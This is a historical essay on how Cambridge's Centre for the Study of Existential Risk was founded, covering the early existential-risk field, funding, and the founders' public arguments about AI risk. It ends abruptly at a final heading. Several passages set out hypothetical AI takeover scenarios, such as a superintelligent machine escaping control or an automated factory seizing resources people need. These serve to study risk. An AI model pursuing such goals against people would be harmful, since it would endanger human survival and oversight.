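# The Founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 to 2015

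## The study of human extinction before the Cambridge centre

The founders of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They announced it in 2012 as a place to study threats to human survival, above all those from new technology. The centre then had no premises, staff or research money, and it made its first research appointments only in autumn 2015. Scientists had already been warning since the 1950s that humanity might destroy itself, and by 2011 a few small groups were treating human extinction as a general problem, whatever its cause.

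### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later worked at Oxford. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the plainest case, but the definition also covers a collapse from which people never recovered and a civilisation that permanently stalled far short of its potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the start of the field to Bostrom's paper.

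"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for worldwide disasters that need not end humanity. Some writers include financial crises, while others set a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population or comparable damage. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum, a risk researcher, used the Second World War to illustrate the difference between global and existential catastrophes. The war was a global catastrophe by some definitions, but it was not an existential one because it had no significant effect on humanity's development over the very long run.

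The difference changes how one weighs a risk, as Carl Shulman, a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, explained to the charity evaluator GiveWell in *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). If humanity would recover from a disaster, one can estimate the harm in lives and economic damage, and compare the value of preventing it with that of handing out mosquito nets. With an existential risk, most of the possible loss is the future generations who would never exist. How much that matters depends on what one thinks is owed to future people, and some philosophers deny that it is bad for possible people never to be born.

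Writers used the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" inconsistently. Baum (2015) explained that his own organisation used "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes causing major permanent harm, which is close to what Bostrom called existential risk. The founders of CSER at first used "existential risk" mainly for dangers from human technology.

### The concerned scientists

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent figures issued a manifesto on the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that the best authorities agreed a war fought with such weapons could "put an end to the human race", killing a minority suddenly and everyone else slowly through disease caused by fallout. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began the Pugwash Conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where scientists first met. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief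 History of Existential Risk*, credit Pugwash with keeping communication open at the height of the Cold War and with background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Scientists in this tradition usually started from one danger in their own field and traced how it could lead to disaster. The best-known examples are the nuclear winter studies of the 1980s, which traced how war would start firestorms, whose smoke would block sunlight and make harvests fail. Beard and Torres find the method too simple for complicated disasters, though they grant that it could influence governments. The method also left a gap, because a specialist in fallout had no particular reason to compare nuclear war with an engineered virus. Bostrom's paper partly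 filled that gap.

Rees came out of this tradition. As a student he was involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which Russell had helped to set up, and he took part in Pugwash in the 1980s, according to CSER (2021). In an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he traced his 2003 book *Our Final Century* to years of talks on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment. The book covered dangers ranging from nuclear weapons and engineered disease to artificial intelligence and high-energy physics experiments. In a sentence that became famous, Rees put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century.

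People often misremember Rees's sentence. Baum, for example, told GiveWell that it gave humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving, which is a much darker claim than one about civilisation. A civilisation can fall and leave survivors who rebuild, so Rees's odds are for global catastrophe, and extinction accounts for only part of them. He did not calculate the figure. The diplomat Crispin Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, doubted it because he had more faith in human ingenuity. Beard and Torres think it has little scientific value, although they accept that it drew public and scholarly attention.

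Rees's standing probably did more for the book than the number did. He was Astronomer Royal and would soon be President of the Royal Society. The philosopher A. C. Grayling opened his review, *Apocalypse Now*, by telling readers that the book's provenance mattered, because it was the work of a distinguished scientist and not an ordinary prophecy of doom. Few other writers on human extinction could count on such an introduction.

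### Who worked on the subject around 2011

The largest academic group was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005, initially for three years. The money came from James Martin, whose gift had also created the Oxford school that housed it. FHI listed four research programmes in its founding announcement. One was on global catastrophic risks, and the others dealt with human enhancement and the effects of future technology.

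Research on enhancement took up much of FHI's effort for some years, partly because there was a grant for it. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), who worked there, recalls that the staff had to deliver the reports promised for a European Union project on the ethics of enhancement, but also used the project to protect their work on questions they cared about more. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in those early years, but in 2008 it published the edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* and held a conference on the subject. From 2011 it turned towards artificial intelligence.

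*Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an online post written when the Cambridge centre was only a possibility, reported that the institute had seven full-time researchers, its largest team to that point. By September 2013 the institute had the equivalent of twelve full-time employees and a budget of about $1.1 million.

The Singularity Institute in California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked outside the universities. It was concerned that a machine more intelligent than people might pursue goals that would destroy them. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed its staff that February. They listed four full-time employees with salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and research fellows who received room, board and, in some cases, a stipend of $1,500 a month. The institute spent roughly $500,000 a year. Its income over the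 previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Tallinn was also a donor. The staff said he had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, and had found nobody.

Baum and Tony Barrett founded the third group, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), in 2011. According to GCRI, the two had met at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. They brought the practices of professional risk assessment to the subject. The institute had no central office, and its people worked from wherever they lived. A larger charity handled its legal and financial affairs.

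That was most of the field. As late as 2013, Shulman could name only five organisations that explicitly identified as working on existential risk, and one of them, CSER, still had no research staff.

Beard and Torres divide the history of this small field into three "waves". Bostrom's paper began the first, which combined utilitarian ethics with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. For this first wave, extinction would be terrible chiefly because it would prevent an immense and happy future. The second wave came after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their resources, and it brought in donors and recruits. Researchers in the third wave study how failures in food supply, climate and government combine, and they share no single ethical theory.

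CSER appears twice in this scheme. Beard and Torres place its founding in the second wave, among the new centres that effective altruists helped to create. They treat a 2018 paper by CSER researchers, on classifying catastrophic risks, as an early landmark of the third wave. The first placement describes CSER's resources better than its ideas. Rees's concerns went back to Pugwash, which Beard and Torres assign to the field's prehistory, and Tallinn was already supporting a group from the first wave. Beard and Torres warn, however, that their waves are not cohesive social groups and that many scholars moved between them.

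### Money, people and reputation

At CSER's tenth-anniversary panel in 2021, Tallinn said that the field had faced three problems in 2011: funding, talent and reputation. He thought academics needed all three before they would have the confidence to "bet" on the subject. As a founder describing the problem his own centre had set out to solve, he probably made the story somewhat neater ten years later. But documents from the time support his account fairly well and show how each shortage made the others worse.

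Reputation most directly affected funding. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research that has established prestige, a track record and a clear place in one discipline, and FHI had none of these at the start. Private donors could be just as hard to persuade. Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute that he accepted many of its most controversial premises, including the danger from badly designed AI, but still would not endorse it. He wanted achievements outsiders could recognise, such as publications or commercially useful inventions, and he noted that the experts best placed to judge its arguments were mostly ignoring them.

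Around the end of 2012 FHI advertised a post and found four highly qualified applicants it would have liked to fund, but it could afford only one. Its grants also drew its researchers towards the funders' interests, so some of their work did little for the reputation of existential risk as a subject. Bostrom liked to point out that the literature on dung beetles was far larger than the literature on human extinction.

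Of the three causes Tallinn gave, a shortage of talent is the weakest as a separate cause. Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher, wrote in the discussion under the funding post that the institute received far more good applications than it had places. Another commenter thought that a lack of suitable staff had been the tighter constraint a few years earlier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's daily operations and later CSER's, expected that constraint to return if a sum like £2 million arrived at short notice, though he believed a more systematic search would overcome it. On this evidence, there were capable people but too few jobs for them, which would have given a young scientist good reason to hesitate before leaving an established discipline.

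### How a British university centre pays its way

A famous university seems an obvious remedy for a poor reputation, but it does much less for the other two shortages, because it can approve a centre, lend it a name and find it a host department without giving it any income. Salaries have to come from outside the university. Most research posts last only as long as the grant that funds them, typically a few years, and the holders are often postdocs (researchers with a doctorate on fixed-term contracts).

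*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives the cost of employing a researcher at FHI. Salary, pension, national insurance, office rent and bare essentials came to about £55,000 a year. Part of this went to the university, including an £8,000 infrastructure charge. Travel, conferences and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time raised the total to around £77,000. A three-year post therefore cost between £165,000 and £231,000.

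The cost of a post also depended on who funded it. Research councils, the public bodies that fund much of British academic research, require "full economic costing", which adds a share of the university's general running costs to each post and makes it considerably more expensive. FHI could usually get this waived for posts funded by a philanthropist. Donations were also more flexible, because an academic grant is tied to a project and seldom covers public outreach or a manager to seek further grants, while a donor may agree to pay for either.

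FHI also used donations to pay researchers who were between grants. By spring 2014 it had spent some of its reserves on two such researchers and had about £100,000 left in reserves and general funds, less than the cost of two researcher-years even at the cheaper rate. Over 80 per cent of its income came from two large projects. The first, on which Bostrom's salary depended, was due to end in August 2015, and the second in April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that.

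A new centre has a harder time getting grants because somebody must write the applications before there is a grant to pay anyone. Seed funding, which consists of small early donations, covers organising and fundraising. It can also help later, when a foundation will pay only part of a project's cost and expects the centre to find the rest.

A centre with a large grant still depends on its host university. FHI received £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, but much of it went unspent. Sandberg blames the Oxford philosophy faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and the hiring freezes that followed. The faculty later declined to renew the remaining staff contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

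## How Price, Tallinn and Rees came to propose the centre, 2011 to November 2012

### The taxi ride

In the last week of August 2011, physicists, philosophers and researchers from several other fields met to discuss the nature of time at "Setting Time Aright", a conference organised by FQxI, which supports research on basic questions in physics. The conference began on a chartered ship from Bergen in Norway, which reached Copenhagen on 29 August, and continued in the city until 1 September. Price, a professor of philosophy at the University of Sydney, where he directed a research group called the Centre for Time, was on the organising committee. He was due to speak on a panel about the universe on the afternoon the ship arrived.

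Tallinn also attended the conference. FQxI's provisional schedule does not list him, but a physicist who heard him speak on 30 August described the talk the next day in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans* (2011). Tallinn said he had no doubt that people would soon create an artificial intelligence superior to themselves, feared it would wipe them out, and wished more people would think about the danger.

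That week Price and Tallinn shared a taxi to a conference dinner. Price later described the ride to the journalist Sophie Hebden. In *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Hebden (2015) writes that Price realised he was sitting next to one of the founders of Skype, thought he had better talk to him, and asked what he did these days. Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from artificial intelligence more seriously.

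Neither Price nor Hebden names the conference, but there is little doubt that it was the FQxI meeting, since Price and Tallinn both attended it and the city and summer match. The day is less certain, but Price had to ask what Tallinn worked on, which suggests that he had not yet heard the talk of 30 August.

Price has reported Tallinn's remark about dying from an AI accident in two slightly different ways. In the University of Cambridge's announcement in November 2012, Price said that Tallinn, "in his pessimistic moments", felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Two months later, in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an article for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) described the two chances as equal and added that Tallinn said he was not always so gloomy. Because Tallinn was describing a mood, the remark is a poor guide to the odds he would have defended.

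Price already knew of the idea that machines might one day improve themselves until they far surpassed people. But he had never met anyone who thought it so urgent, let alone someone who had spent his career in software, and he admired Tallinn's determination to do something about it. The two met privately soon afterwards.

The physicist who wrote the Backreaction post expected AI to take much longer than Tallinn did, doubted that an intelligent species would destroy life without a reason, and did not see why human extinction should matter if something cleverer took over. Even so, the physicist thought Tallinn had raised a good point and wanted somebody to look for better evidence than a blog post could offer. Price, unlike the physicist, was about to take up a position from which he could get other people to work on the question. He too had doubts, and wrote in 2013 that he had yet to see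 a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi.

### Price between two circles

Price was leaving Sydney to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. According to CSER's *Huw Price*, his books were about truth, naturalism and the direction of time, and he claimed no expertise in artificial intelligence or any other science the centre would study. He noticed that his new chair was named after a man who had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. He already knew Rees, then Master of Trinity College, where Price became a fellow.

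Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst between these two activists, and their respective circles". The two circles had little to do with each other. Tallinn's contacts included the AI theorists he supported in California, while Rees knew senior scientists, arms-control campaigners and fellow members of the House of Lords. Years later, in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price described his role in much the same way. He called himself "an enabler" and the work "academic engineering", by which he meant building the communities of researchers that such problems would need. He also named AI as the risk that worried him most for his grandchildren.

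Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had started a video-game company after his country became independent. He later helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, and by 2012 he was an investor. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* also lists him as a former investor in and director of DeepMind, the AI company. He put close to $200,000 into the centre at the start, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. He was also famous, even among Cambridge academics. When Price took him to dinner at Trinity, colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for Skype, which kept them in touch with distant grandchildren.

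Rees had the scientific standing on this subject that the other two lacked, and a centre for catastrophic risks fitted his existing ambitions for the university. In 2005 he had moved away from full-time research to spend more time on science policy as President of the Royal Society. According to CSER's account of its anniversary panel, he had also consistently pressed Cambridge to engage with "big picture" policy questions. He argued that the university could bring experts together and make government policy more rigorous, and that it should contribute because it was arguably the top science university in Europe.

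### The intelligence stairway

By January 2012 people outside Cambridge had heard that Price was planning something. *New xrisk organizations*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, which had many readers interested in AI risk, listed "Huw Price at Cambridge" among the people its author had heard were working to set up new groups. The post's date comes from *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a later thread on another forum that reproduces the list. The list is hearsay, but it suggests that Price had an organisation in mind before all three founders had agreed on one.

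According to Hebden, the agreement came about after Price talked to Rees in Cambridge and the two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at the university so that all three could meet. She doesn't give the lecture's title or date, but her description fits well with "The intelligence stairway", which Tallinn gave at Corpus Christi College at 5.30 pm on 1 February 2012. The university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which connects academics with officials and companies, hosted the lecture, and no places were left by the day it took place (CSaP 2012).

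Tallinn's stairway was a history of what has controlled the Earth's future. Evolution began about four billion years ago, when physical systems appeared that could copy themselves, and it eventually produced human beings. People then became better than evolution at reshaping the world to suit themselves, so technological progress replaced evolution as the main force shaping the future. In each case a process had produced something more powerful than itself, and Tallinn asked whether this would happen again once people built computers cleverer than their makers. Such a computer would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do the range of things human intelligence does, and it could take over technological progress from people.

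Loveless (2012), in *The Intelligence Stairway*, a report for the host centre, records Tallinn's view that AGI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in an AI program. Tallinn estimated that about 300 people in the world might be able to create it, and he complained that nobody regulated the field. He hoped that greater awareness would start a move towards rules against such accidents. He did not claim to know how likely AGI was, only that the probability was above zero and that this was enough to make it worth attention.

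In the Memex post *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?*, the blogger John Naughton described the lecture's packed audience as "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener, sceptical almost to the point of derision, thought Tallinn made far too much of chess programs and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Naughton could not follow the step from superintelligent machines to environmental catastrophe. His colleague Anil Madhavapeddy called AGI "an unfortunate distraction". He thought ordinary insecure software was the more urgent danger, because a computer virus might set off a physical system by mistake.

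Yet Naughton left wondering, much as the founders did, whether someone should be thinking about what the few hundred AGI researchers were doing, since scientists already worried about where biotechnology and nanotechnology might lead. He also wondered whether people dismissed the danger only because they could not imagine a machine cleverer than themselves.

Tallinn also spoke on the same theme in Vancouver on 16 February, under the title *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, and CSER's *The Intelligence Stairway* (2012) records a version he gave at Price's old university in Sydney, posted that July. On the Cambridge visit he met Price and Rees, and according to Hebden the three agreed at that meeting to establish the centre. If "The intelligence stairway" was the lecture she meant, they probably agreed around the beginning of February 2012. The dinner at Trinity may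 have taken place on the same visit, though Price does not say so.

### Three founders, three centres

The three men agreed to found a centre but had somewhat different ideas of what it should be. At the tenth-anniversary panel, Tallinn recalled three visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, a centre that would increase the subject's influence in the world, and a place for "hardcore", in-depth thinking and academic research.

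CSER did not say in its summary of the panel which founder held which vision. The government links surely fit Rees, given what he had been asking of the university. The other two are harder to assign. Tallinn was travelling between universities to win attention for the subject, which sounds like wider influence, but he also supported technical research, and in 2021 he was still saying that the field needed more "research muscle". Price and Rees were both career academics, but Price described his own part as connecting people, and in the November announcement he wanted Cambridge to give these issues "prominence and academic respectability". Each founder probably wanted some of all three.

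They also differed over which danger to prioritise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was still at FHI, commented on betterthanwell's LessWrong post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) that Tallinn and Price were very concerned about AI, while Rees put biological risks first at the time. Rees had offered bets that a biological disaster would kill about a million people in the coming years.

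The taxi conversation and the lecture had both been about AI. Hebden credits Rees's influence for the centre's quick move to a wider range of topics, including synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). She was writing three years later and describes no particular discussion, but her account fits what Rees had been writing about since 2003.

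The wider scope also had a practical advantage. Price wrote of meeting a Cambridge zoologist who worried most about deadly designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. A centre for AI risk alone would have had little to offer him. Price later said in the Templeton interview that sharp lines between kinds of risk would cut across researchers' real interests and make it harder to build a community.

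### The website of June 2012

The founders first presented their plan to the public on a website, which Price dates to June 2012. They called it "The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk". The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), a news item of 29 June, reproduces much of the text.

The text opens with the worry that human inventions could soon create "extinction-level risks" for everyone. It lists four sources of danger: progress in AI, developments in biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and the possible extreme effects of human-caused climate change. Four months after Tallinn's lecture, AI was still first on the list but was now one topic among several. The founders admitted that they could not say how serious the risks were. With so much at stake, they thought this uncertainty was itself a reason for concern, and they called for much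 more scientific investigation.

Price, Tallinn and Rees made clear that the centre was still a plan. They aimed "to establish" a multidisciplinary research centre within the university to study and mitigate existential risks. They would develop a prospectus over the coming months, and they welcomed enquiries and offers of support. The Project consisted of the three of them, and the new name, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, referred to the centre they hoped to create.

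The founders offered supporters a centre at Cambridge. They wrote that there was "nowhere on the planet better suited to house such a centre", and that they wanted to direct a small fraction of the university's intellectual resources, and of its reputation, towards the problem. They were quite open about wanting to use its reputation. An old scientific university could give some respectability to a subject that serious academics hesitated to touch, even before the centre had published anything.

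The founders named three Cambridge advisers:

- David Cleevely, founding director of the Centre for Science and Policy, which had hosted Tallinn's lecture
- Tim Crane, a philosopher who held the university's Knightbridge chair
- David Spiegelhalter, whose professorship was in how the public understands risk

Five more advisers came from elsewhere: Nick Bostrom of FHI, the philosopher David Chalmers, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT, and Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law and public policy at Duke University. Tegmark had served with Price on the organising committee of the Copenhagen conference.

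The list is slightly odd for a project that grew out of a worry about AI. It has three philosophers and no AI researcher, and its only biologist worked at Harvard. The founders seem to have started with people they could reach easily, and the later, much larger board filled some of the gaps.

On LessWrong, a commenter on *New xrisk organization at Cambridge University* objected to Bostrom's involvement. The commenter admired his work but feared that if the same few people advised every organisation in the field, the organisations would all share the same blind spots. The commenter wanted creative people to think about extinction independently of one another. The objection had some force, since a new centre would add more to the field if it did not simply repeat Oxford's thinking. But the founders also needed someone who already knew the subject, and in 2012 very few people did.

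In that LessWrong post, a short notice that the Cambridge centre had joined the other groups, betterthanwell dated the centre to April 2012, two months before the website's launch. Either some version of the plan was public by then or betterthanwell got the month wrong. For the website, Price's date of June seems safer, because it agrees with a news item from the time, whereas betterthanwell had first heard of the centre only an hour before writing.

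### The announcement of November 2012

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced the plan. By then Rees had stepped down as Master of Trinity. The university's article began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" that would be the last invention people would ever need to make. It then introduced a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer who had come together "to propose a new centre".

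The university's article is mostly about AI, although it lists the centre's topics as biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence", as if AI were an afterthought. Price is the only founder it quotes directly, Tallinn's views on the future of intelligence take up several paragraphs, and Rees appears mainly as the author of two books on catastrophe. Rees had widened the centre's list of subjects, but the public explanation for the centre was still largely the concern about AI that had begun with the conversation in the taxi. Newspapers also focused on AI and printed many pictures of the Terminator.

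Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in touch with the founders, described the publicity as a deliberate and well-organised "media splash". The university wrote that prominent people in science, policy, law, risk and computing were signing up as advisers and that the project was gathering momentum "even in its earliest days", but did not mention premises, staff or a budget.

Readers could easily miss that plans for the Centre were still at an early stage. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) mixed up the two names, reporting that the university had announced a research centre called the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *The end of the world is nigh* (2012), was more accurate. Its author wrote on 25 November that the Project "will be developing a prospectus" for the Centre, as the founders had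 promised in June.

### What "founded in 2012" means

On 26 November, when someone on LessWrong pointed out that the centre did not appear to have published anything, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that it did not yet exist "in a practical sense". Price, Tallinn and Rees had founded it, but they employed nobody and were still gathering seed funding. The LessWrong post's author expected it to launch the following year. In January 2013 the note under Price's *New York Times* article still described him as a co-founder of "the project to establish" the centre.

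CSER's biography of Price gives 2012 as the year of the centre's founding, which is reasonable if it means the year the three founders made their plan public. But in its tenth-anniversary article of December 2021, the centre counted from the taxi ride, when Price had not yet introduced Tallinn to Rees and there was no agreement to found anything.

The date of the first appointment is also uncertain. Hebden writes that the centre brought in Ó hÉigeartaigh in November 2012 to help it grow. But on 26 November he wrote on LessWrong that he worked for FHI and was "not involved officially with CSER". He could have joined in the last four days of the month, but it seems more likely that he first helped informally and that Hebden, or the people she interviewed, later counted this as the start of the job.

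In April 2015, almost three years after the website went up, Hebden still described the centre as a network of people that was not yet "a physical place". She expected its first three postdocs to be in place by that summer.

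## The founders' public argument for studying technological risk

The founders had no researchers and no results, so they could offer the public only an argument. In August 2012, Price and Tallinn wrote *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They reported that some commentators wanted people to treat AI like a suspicious package, because it might eventually blow up in our faces. They pointed out that AI differs from a parcel because people can still influence what will be inside. They also quoted the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who was asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people and replied, "Yes, but only briefly", since he saw nothing to stop them from going much further.

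The university developed the case in its November announcement, and Price made it most fully in his *New York Times* essay of January 2013. Rees made a related but different case in his articles and lectures.

### Price's three propositions

In the essay Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, a peak on which people have lived for hundreds of generations and from which they dominate the surrounding country. He summed up his argument in three propositions:

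1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent. Evolution produced them under tight constraints. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, survive in a hazardous environment, run on limited energy and develop by mutation and selection from whatever existed before.
2. Human intelligence is nevertheless essential to us. It accounts for our success, and it is more or less who we are.
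3. Technology is likely to let people bypass the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

The first proposition allows for minds better than human ones. If evolution had already found the best possible design, a machine might equal a human mind but could never surpass it. Price conceded that this was possible, but thought it would be surprising if the best possible design were also small enough to fit through a birth canal. The second proposition explains why a change in intelligence would matter so much. Human intelligence has stayed roughly constant for many thousands of years, so people have never lived through a change in it.

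Price recognised that the third proposition was the most contested, and he did not give it a precise date. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, quotes him as calling it "a reasonable prediction" that intelligence would escape biology in this century or the next.

Even if all three propositions are true, disaster does not follow. Price concluded only that life would no longer be "business as usual", and he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through in reasonable shape. He was also unsure whether "we" would by then be humans living among superior machines, humans with artificially extended minds, or something posthuman. Some people would welcome artificially extended minds, so the argument does not show whether this very large change would be a catastrophe.

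### The intelligence explosion and the gorillas

To explain how machines might surpass people, the university cited Good, who had trained at Cambridge and broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, although the university wrote that it was for *New Scientist*.

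Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps. Chalmers, later one of the Cambridge project's advisers, expected the following sequence unless a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention interrupted it:

- People build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Soon afterwards there is a machine more intelligent than any human.
- Soon after that there is a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

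Good's reasoning mainly supports the last step, because the cycle begins only when a machine is better than its makers at designing machines. The earlier steps need separate support, and the last could still fail if each improvement turned out to be much harder than the one before.

The University of Cambridge supported the first step partly with Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles about every two years. Price and Tallinn argued that thinking requires no more complexity than fits in a human skull, and that it would be irresponsible to assume computers would never reach that level. Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide, because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. His timescale was therefore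 close to Price's, even though he doubted the argument from chips.

People who quote Good usually leave out a condition. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat includes the condition in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* and reports that Good later changed his mind. Good had opened the 1965 paper by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a biographical note written in 1998 for an award ceremony, but not read out there, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", since international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. The university presented Good only as the optimist of 1965 and missed his later view, which was bleaker than Price's.

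Price used gorillas to explain how a more intelligent machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. He said in the announcement that humans are driving gorillas to extinction by controlling their environment in ways that suit humans, with little active hostility involved. In his essay, he described an automated factory with the simple goal of making IKEA furniture, which might calculate that it could make far more by seizing resources people need to live. In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, one commenter praised Price for understanding that AI need not be malicious to be dangerous, and for not mentioning the *Terminator* films.

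The comparison is weaker as a prediction, because people will design the machines and can try to choose their goals, whereas gorillas did not design humans. A machine also might not compete with people for long. After Tallinn's Cambridge lecture, Anil Madhavapeddy, whose comments appear on Memex, argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would look for better resources than the Earth's, perhaps on the gas giants, and would have no reason to hurry. But it would still have to start with the resources on Earth, and gorillas are in difficulty because humans have plans for the places where they live.

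### Price's replies to the sceptics

Some people object that nobody can say what intelligence is, so the claim that machines will have more of it is unclear. Price advised them to ask what intelligence does. Humans control their environment better than other species do, and one can ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether machines might do this better still. To the complaint that "control" was just as vague, he replied that machines already control things, such as cars.

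This deals with the definition but leaves a harder problem, which is that controlling a car and controlling a planet may have little in common. A machine could be far better than people at many such tasks without being better at all of them. Chalmers had considered a similar worry, that there may be no single property to measure and compare. A LessWrong commenter noted that Chalmers had also restated the argument without the concept of intelligence. His version needs only some capacity that machines can have to a greater degree than people, that they can use to increase that same capacity, and whose growth changes something people care about. Whether such a capacity exists is an empirical question.

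Others think minds and computers differ in kind. At Tallinn's lecture, a listener who was apparently an economist, according to Memex, doubted that computers could ever understand context, and concluded that the only precaution needed was to make sure they never did. Price was willing to suppose that computers would never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he asked why they would need these abilities to control the environment more effectively than people do.

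Chalmers answered the philosophical versions of this objection in more detail. John Searle had argued that a perfect imitation of a brain might still lack a mind. Chalmers replied that a machine that behaves as if it were superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. Roger Penrose had argued that the brain does something no ordinary computer can do. Chalmers replied that, even if Penrose is right, people might build an artificial system that uses the same physical processes. These replies seem to require only that the brain is some kind of physical mechanism, which a dualist about the mind would deny.

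The third objection was AI's poor record, and in 2013 it had some force. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Price gave a two-part answer. In the first part, "the blow to the head", he argued that biology has already produced intelligence, mostly with "the glop inside our skulls", so anyone who understood how could do it artificially, at least in principle. In the second, "the blow from below", he challenged sceptics to say how far AI could advance. If a machine could match a fish or an early mammal, they would have to identify what biology did next that no machine could do. Price had no idea what that could be.

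Both arguments are aimed at people who think machine intelligence is impossible. A record of missed dates is better evidence about how long it will take than about whether it can happen, and Price conceded a good deal on timing. He wrote that understanding the brain might be beyond us for the foreseeable future, but then asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it.

Eyal Dechter, an AI researcher, responded three days after the essay appeared online, writing in *Is AI scary?* (Dechter, 2013) that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent many months working on a somewhat evolutionary algorithm, and he thought this made his pessimism about the technology informed. His experience was good evidence of how hard the work was in 2013, but much weaker evidence about the following century or two, the period Price had in mind. By 2026, AI had advanced so far that few people could still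 base an argument on its history of failure, though this progress does not show whether the outcome will be good or bad.

### What the seat-belt analogy establishes

Price closed with a comparison he borrowed from Tallinn. Most people agree that wearing a seat belt makes sense, even though an accident is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse. Likewise, people can think a disaster is worth studying without expecting it to happen.

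The argument weighs the cost of research against the loss it could prevent. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *r* the fraction of that chance which research would remove, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the research. The research is worth paying for if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of everyone dying is one in 10,000 and that research removes one ten-thousandth of it. With seven billion people alive, the research would save 70 lives on average, which is a respectable return for a small centre. Rees made the same point without the arithmetic in *Watching the doomsday clock together*, writing that even a tiny percentage reduction in the risks would justify the centre.

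The analogy therefore shows at most that study is worth its cost. It provides no evidence that *p* is large. It also depends on the assumption that *r* is above zero, which is reasonable for seat belts because engineers have crash tests and accident records. In 2013 nobody had comparable evidence that academic research would make AI safer.

Another difficulty is that when the possible loss is the whole of humanity, the calculation justifies a little research on almost any far-fetched threat, and a centre cannot study them all. Rees gave the centre the job of deciding which threats were science fiction and which were credible enough for a risk register. That seems to meet the difficulty as well as anything could, provided the centre is willing to drop subjects as well as add them. Price was rightly much more confident about the need to study AI risk than about what the study would find, as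 he later explained in *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024).

### When scholars are embarrassed

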